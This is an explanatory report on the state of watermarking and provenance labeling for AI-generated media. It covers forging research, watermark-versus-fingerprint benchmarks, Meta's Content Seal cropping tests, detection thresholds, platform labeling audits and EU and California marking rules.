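Earlier methods of forging a watermark needed thousands of pictures carrying the same hidden message, or copies of the same picture with and without the watermark. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) forged watermarks using only one marked picture, without access to the watermarking software or any detector.

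Souček and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained a network to recognize unnatural patterns in pictures without showing it any real watermarks. Training took 60 hours on eight GPUs, but the network then works against different watermarks with no further training. It estimates the watermark in a single watermarked picture, and the attacker can then add that watermark to other pictures. The researchers tested four post-hoc methods, including Meta's own Video Seal, on 100 pictures and report that the approach can forge watermarks effectively, though some methods resist it better than others.

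The attack exploits watermarks that depend too little on the picture. Many networks learn to add nearly the same pattern to every picture, because their training doesn't penalize it. A forger could use that pattern to flood a platform with false alarms or, if a news agency watermarks its genuine photographs, to make a fake look genuine.

Souček and colleagues didn't test Stable Signature or DistSeal, but built-in watermarks are probably no safer than post-hoc ones. A post-hoc service can change its message by date or by user, which makes it hard to collect images with the same message. A built-in watermark puts one fixed signature in every picture, so anyone with the open weights can generate thousands of matching samples, which the older forging methods needed.

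### Recovering lost provenance records

Under the C2PA standard, the soft binding that leads back to a lost provenance record can be either a watermark or a fingerprint. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni compared the two on the same altered files in October 2026, in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They work for a company that develops provenance software, but it made none of the methods they tested. All the watermarks were post-hoc, because a built-in watermark can't be added to existing media.

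The image test used product photographs, a registry of nearly 99,000 pictures, and 35 kinds of alteration, ranging from mild compression to screenshots and pasting the picture onto another photograph.

| Medium | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (TrustMark, DINOv2-S) | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio (AudioSeal, Chromaprint) | 24% | 67% | 71% |
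| Video (Video Seal, ISCC Video-Code) | 92% | 62% | 92% |

For images, the watermark was more robust to added noise and text, while the fingerprint was more robust to padding and slight rotation. Neither survived large crops or screenshots, which are among the most common ways images lose their metadata. Even with both methods, nearly a third of the altered copies couldn't be linked to their records.

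In a separate test on 46 clips, Meta's AudioSeal read 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression at a common setting. The 24% audio figure comes from harsher alterations and a stricter rule that all 16 bits had to be right. Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint survived changes of pitch, tempo or speed.

The video result is weaker than it looks because it doesn't show that the watermark can pick the right record out of a large registry. Video Seal rarely returns all 256 bits intact after compression, so Kazempourradi and colleagues counted a success when enough bits matched the key they already expected. This can confirm a suspected origin. The fingerprint test did require finding the right clip without a suspected match, but among only 443 clips.

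The benchmark also independently supports the Meta group's insistence on a calculated false positive rate. TrustMark's own decoder reports a watermark whenever it can repair the bits into a valid message. When the researchers tried each unmarked image in four forms, the decoder reported a watermark in 6% to 15% of the images, depending on the version. These false matches disappeared when the researchers required 74 of 100 bits in the same readings to match an expected message.

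Pixel Seal, one of Meta's newer tools, behaved as the coin-flip calculation predicts. On 85 unmarked pictures, at most 158 of its 256 bits matched any message tried, below the threshold of 167. That is too few pictures to establish a false-positive rate of one in a million, but the test is a useful check by people outside Meta. AudioSeal can't reach that rate by matching bits, because a random 16-bit message has a one-in-65,536 chance of matching exactly.

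Fingerprints also produce false matches. Shops reuse one design across many products. When the researchers counted those near-copies as different items, they had to set the thresholds so strictly that every image fingerprint found less than a quarter of the altered copies. Watermarking can disrupt fingerprinting too. Adding a TrustMark watermark changed the ISCC Image-Code, a standardized fingerprint, so much that 62% of pictures no longer matched their unmarked originals. A service that uses both has to compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

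Fingerprints are vulnerable to deliberate attacks too. An attacker who knew the method could make every picture in the test unrecognizable to the learned fingerprints by changing pixels by at most 2 of 256 brightness levels. Forging a match took slightly larger changes. At 4 levels, an attacker could make 87% of unrelated pictures match a chosen target under the fingerprint that had recovered the most altered copies. Forging succeeded only 6% of the time at 16 levels against PDQ, an older and simpler fingerprint from Meta, but small changes could still hide a picture from it. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore advise services to treat a match as a pointer to a possible record that someone still has to confirm, and never as evidence that the file is authentic.

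## Deployed systems: how watermarks and labels perform in use

Few companies have adopted built-in watermarks for their image products. In a June 2026 talk, Fernandez said that production systems are post-hoc "almost all the time", except for text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image, Adobe's TrustMark and Meta's Pixel Seal are all post-hoc.

### Why companies add watermarks after generation

Fernandez explained the preference by imagining a company that adopts Tree-Ring, which hides its pattern in the generator's starting noise. To find the pattern, the detector has to run the generation process backwards, which takes about ten seconds per image, far too slow to check every upload to Facebook or Instagram. When the company replaces its generator, it has to check each image against both the old and new models, which doubles the computation. If it also sells cameras or smart glasses, their photographs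 need a post-hoc watermark anyway because no generator made them.

Stable Signature avoids some of these problems. Its extractor reads an image in one pass, and a company could probably fine-tune a new generator's decoder to work with the old extractor. But somebody still has to alter every new generator, and Fernandez said that generator developers don't like others interfering with their models. The watermarking team can improve a post-hoc program without touching the generator.

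Fernandez still considers watermarks added during generation more secure against deliberate removal than those added afterward. But building the watermark into the generator has less benefit for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, because its customers can't skip a watermarking step after generation either.

Post-hoc watermarks are harder to use on video. In a November 2025 engineering post, Meta described adding them at scale to identify AI-generated videos, find out who posted a clip first, and record which camera or tool made it. With the first version, streaming a video at the same quality took about 20% more data, because the watermark adds detail that compresses poorly. Meta's engineers reduced this increase by choosing which frames to mark.

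Meta also saw flaws in videos that had scored well on standard quality measures, so it paid people to inspect the videos. The available graphics chips couldn't encode video, and moving frames between processors wasted time. After tuning, ordinary processors came within 5% of the graphics chips' speed and were cheaper to run at scale. Meta called the system's detection accuracy excellent but gave no figure.

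### Content Seal and the cropping tests

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on July 7, 2026, with a watermark called Content Seal and a preview of a public web tool for detecting it. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), the hidden signal stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted".

Within days, Reuters tested the tool on 40 Muse Image pictures. It verified all the originals but only 45% of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that it had designed the watermark to survive common edits, though heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a big improvement over catching none.

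Because the sample was only forty pictures, the true miss rate for similar crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, even if those pictures were typical. Cropping also caused misses in a later test by AI or Not, a company that sells a competing passive detector. Meta's tool recognized 101 of 103 untouched pictures but only 36 of 102 cropped ones. It recognized 5 of 52 cropped landscapes and other scenes, compared with 31 of 50 cropped pictures of people, food and objects.

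AI or Not reported that its own detector flagged 100 of the 102 crops as AI-generated. But every picture in the test came from Meta AI, so the result doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags real photographs. Reuters also tested only Muse Image pictures, so neither test measured Content Seal's false positive rate.

Content Seal seems to handle cropping worse than Stable Signature did in the lab, where the extractor detected 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their size. It's hard to say why, because Meta hasn't said how it embeds Content Seal. The company told Engadget that the Muse Image version is proprietary, although it had released earlier versions openly (*Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*). Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) also note in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that Meta hasn't publicly documented the image and video watermarks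 in its products. Given Fernandez's account of industry practice, Content Seal is probably post-hoc.

Meta's advice to users also looks overconfident given the cropping tests. In its FAQ, quoted by Engadget, Meta tells users that a negative result means the image is "unlikely" to have come from the Meta AI app or website. If half the cropped pictures people check come from Muse Image and the tool misses 55% of those, about 35% of the pictures with a negative result would be from Muse Image, even with no false alarms. Engadget's reporter also found that the tool couldn't identify pictures from Meta's older models.

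OpenAI is more cautious on the help page for its detection tool. It tells users that a file with no detected signal could still have come from OpenAI, and lists possible reasons, such as cropping, compression or an unsupported product.

Meta has since extended its tool to video and audio files, according to a European Broadcasting Union survey of public detectors (EBU, 2026). The survey, written after the summer, still listed cropping as a limitation.

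### Should the extractor be public?

If Meta published Content Seal's extractor, outsiders could investigate these failures. They could also attack the watermark more easily, which is why Fernandez and colleagues advised owners of Stable Signature models to keep the extractor private. Meta publishes the extractors of its research tools but not the one in its product. This protects the product as long as its extractor uses different weights from the published ones, but then tests of the research tools may not apply to the product.

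An open-source watermark extractor would help platforms identify each other's images. Fernandez said detecting other companies' content requires cooperation across the industry, and asked whether such an extractor is "even possible".

Some developers have already accepted the risk of making a watermark detector public. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) reports that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use an open-source watermarking library in some of their open-weight image models. The library includes software for both adding and reading watermarks, so anybody can use it to check an image or to forge a watermark.

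A web service keeps the extractor private while letting the public check images. An attacker can still submit one edited copy after another until the watermark disappears, so the owner has to limit access. Engadget's reporter reached Meta's daily limit after a handful of images and couldn't see the reason for it. Such limits slow these attacks but also hinder journalists who have many images to check. Google's SynthID tools return a yes-or-no answer without a score, which gives attackers less information. But without a score, Nemecek and colleagues couldn't measure the robustness of Google's deployed image and audio watermarks.

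They propose letting independent auditors send watermarked and unwatermarked files to a company's detector and count the errors. Auditors could measure detection rates, false positives and robustness this way without seeing inside the extractor. They would need inside access to confirm that the company uses the certified threshold and key and stores the key safely. An accredited laboratory could check those under a confidentiality agreement, as already happens with cryptographic products in the United States. For a commercial generator, this seems better than publishing the extractor, because the public gets a reliable error rate and attackers learn very little.

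### Missing thresholds

Even an open extractor is hard to assess without a detection threshold. Nemecek and colleagues found that Meta publishes no threshold for Pixel Seal or Video Seal, so they had to choose their own. They required at least 148 of the 256 bits to match, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. The passive detector that Fernandez and colleagues criticized in 2023 had a similar rate.

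At this threshold, Pixel Seal's watermark was detected in all five test images, both after JPEG compression and with added noise. But the weakest noisy image had only about 157 matching bits, too few to pass the threshold for a one-in-a-million false positive rate, which is roughly 166. A company could therefore advertise a high detection rate using one threshold and a low false positive rate using another.

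In a larger test, the researchers set each threshold using 500 unwatermarked files, then tested 500 watermarked ones. Pixel Seal detected every image after JPEG compression and after milder noise. Video Seal detected every clip after a speed change and 98% after added noise. The results are encouraging for ordinary edits, but the test didn't include cropping, which defeated Content Seal.

AudioSeal is the only Meta watermark that the company has explicitly said it uses on audio in its AI products. Meta publishes a threshold score of 0.5 for it, but only one of five noisy clips reached that score. When the researchers tested 500 other clips with a threshold of 0.127, which they had set for a 1% false positive rate, AudioSeal detected 93% of the noisy ones. The clips differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Lowering the threshold did not help when they played the audio 25%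 faster, and AudioSeal detected only 3% of those clips.

### Labels on social media

Signed provenance records help viewers only if a platform reads them and displays a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested this in 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

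This figure isn't directly comparable with the 45% of cropped images that Meta's tool recognized. Indicator measured the whole process, in which a post can go unlabeled because the generator added no record, the record got lost, or the platform ignored it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Platforms could also check for a watermark and not show the result.

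Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 and found some improvement. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube now labeled all the OpenAI content. But according to IPTC, the press-industry body behind a widely used photo metadata standard, AI companies still used different formats for their disclosures. OpenAI and Google used different versions of signed C2PA records, while Meta AI used an ordinary IPTC metadata field, which anyone can edit.

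| Platform | Metadata it checked | AI images it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | IPTC field | Some from Meta AI |
| LinkedIn | C2PA | OpenAI and Google |
| Pinterest | Both, but not Google's version of C2PA | OpenAI and Meta AI |

These failures came from decisions about which formats to write and read, not from broken cryptographic signatures. The companies could fix them without new research, but lost metadata would still be a problem.

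Meta has also had trouble deciding what deserves a label. In May 2024, it began labeling a wider range of AI content when it detected standard AI indicators or users disclosed that they had used AI, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* (Hilbert, Greene and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to decide which AI edits are significant enough to mention. Meta changed its approach after the labels failed to meet users' expectations, and they now read "AI Info". A perfect watermark wouldn't solve this problem, because it can show that someone used an AI tool but not whether the change matters to a viewer.

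### Who adds watermarks, and who can check them

Many generators still don't mark their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking, which includes metadata as well as watermarks. Only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. The survey came before the European marking rules took effect, so adoption may have risen since.

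SynthID is the closest thing to a shared industry watermark. Google has used it on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's announcement. The summary also lists OpenAI, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao as adopters. OpenAI now puts both SynthID and a signed C2PA record in supported images, so an image that loses its C2PA metadata may still carry the watermark.

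But sharing a watermark hasn't given the public one place to check everything. OpenAI's tool checks only for content from OpenAI, and Google's public detector is limited to content made with Google's AI, according to the EBU. Meta's Content Seal is a separate system, and TikTok has its own detector for ByteDance's products. A journalist with an image of unknown origin may have to try each service, and four negative results still wouldn't rule out some other generator. Google has announced a paid service for businesses that it says will identify media from its own models and others.

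Shared technology also gives attackers a more valuable target. The EBU reports that people have already built tools they claim can remove SynthID watermarks. It also saw SynthID fail on a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image, which takes no technical skill to make.

Passive detection doesn't depend on cooperation between companies. In summer 2026, NVIDIA introduced a passive detector that looks for statistical and frequency traces in videos from a wide range of generators. NVIDIA says these traces survive compression. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

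### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, which Rijsbosch and colleagues quote, requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) also requires organizations that deploy these systems to disclose deepfakes.

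These duties took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marking. That grace period has just ended. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

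The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice, which signatories can use to demonstrate compliance. It generally calls for several layers of marking, such as metadata combined with a watermark. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Commission hasn't found any single technique that meets the Act's standards. OpenAI's combination of SynthID and C2PA fits this layered approach.

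California's AI Transparency Act, as written, is similarly demanding. It requires a disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible", as quoted by Nemecek and colleagues. The state postponed the law's start date to match the European one.

Neither jurisdiction has said what detection rate counts as robust, so regulators have no agreed threshold for judging Content Seal's 45% detection rate on cropped images. Under the EU code, companies test with their own methods until common benchmarks exist. Nemecek and colleagues suggest requiring at least 90% detection after a standard set of edits, with at most 1% false positives. Content Seal would fail that requirement if the edits included crops like those Reuters made.

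The European rules leave a large gap for open-weight models. Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as apps and websites, but not to the models inside them. Open-source systems get no exemption, but the guidelines only encourage model developers to build marking into the model, according to the law firms William Fry and Addleshaw Goddard. A company that turns an open-weight model into an image app must therefore mark the app's pictures, while a developer who publishes only the weights doesn't have to make the model watermark its output.

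A developer could run a compliant app with a post-hoc watermark and release the same model without one. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that the Act places no duties on end users, so someone who downloads the unmarked model and runs it at home doesn't have to add a watermark. Stable Signature was designed for this situation, but developers would still have to choose to use it.
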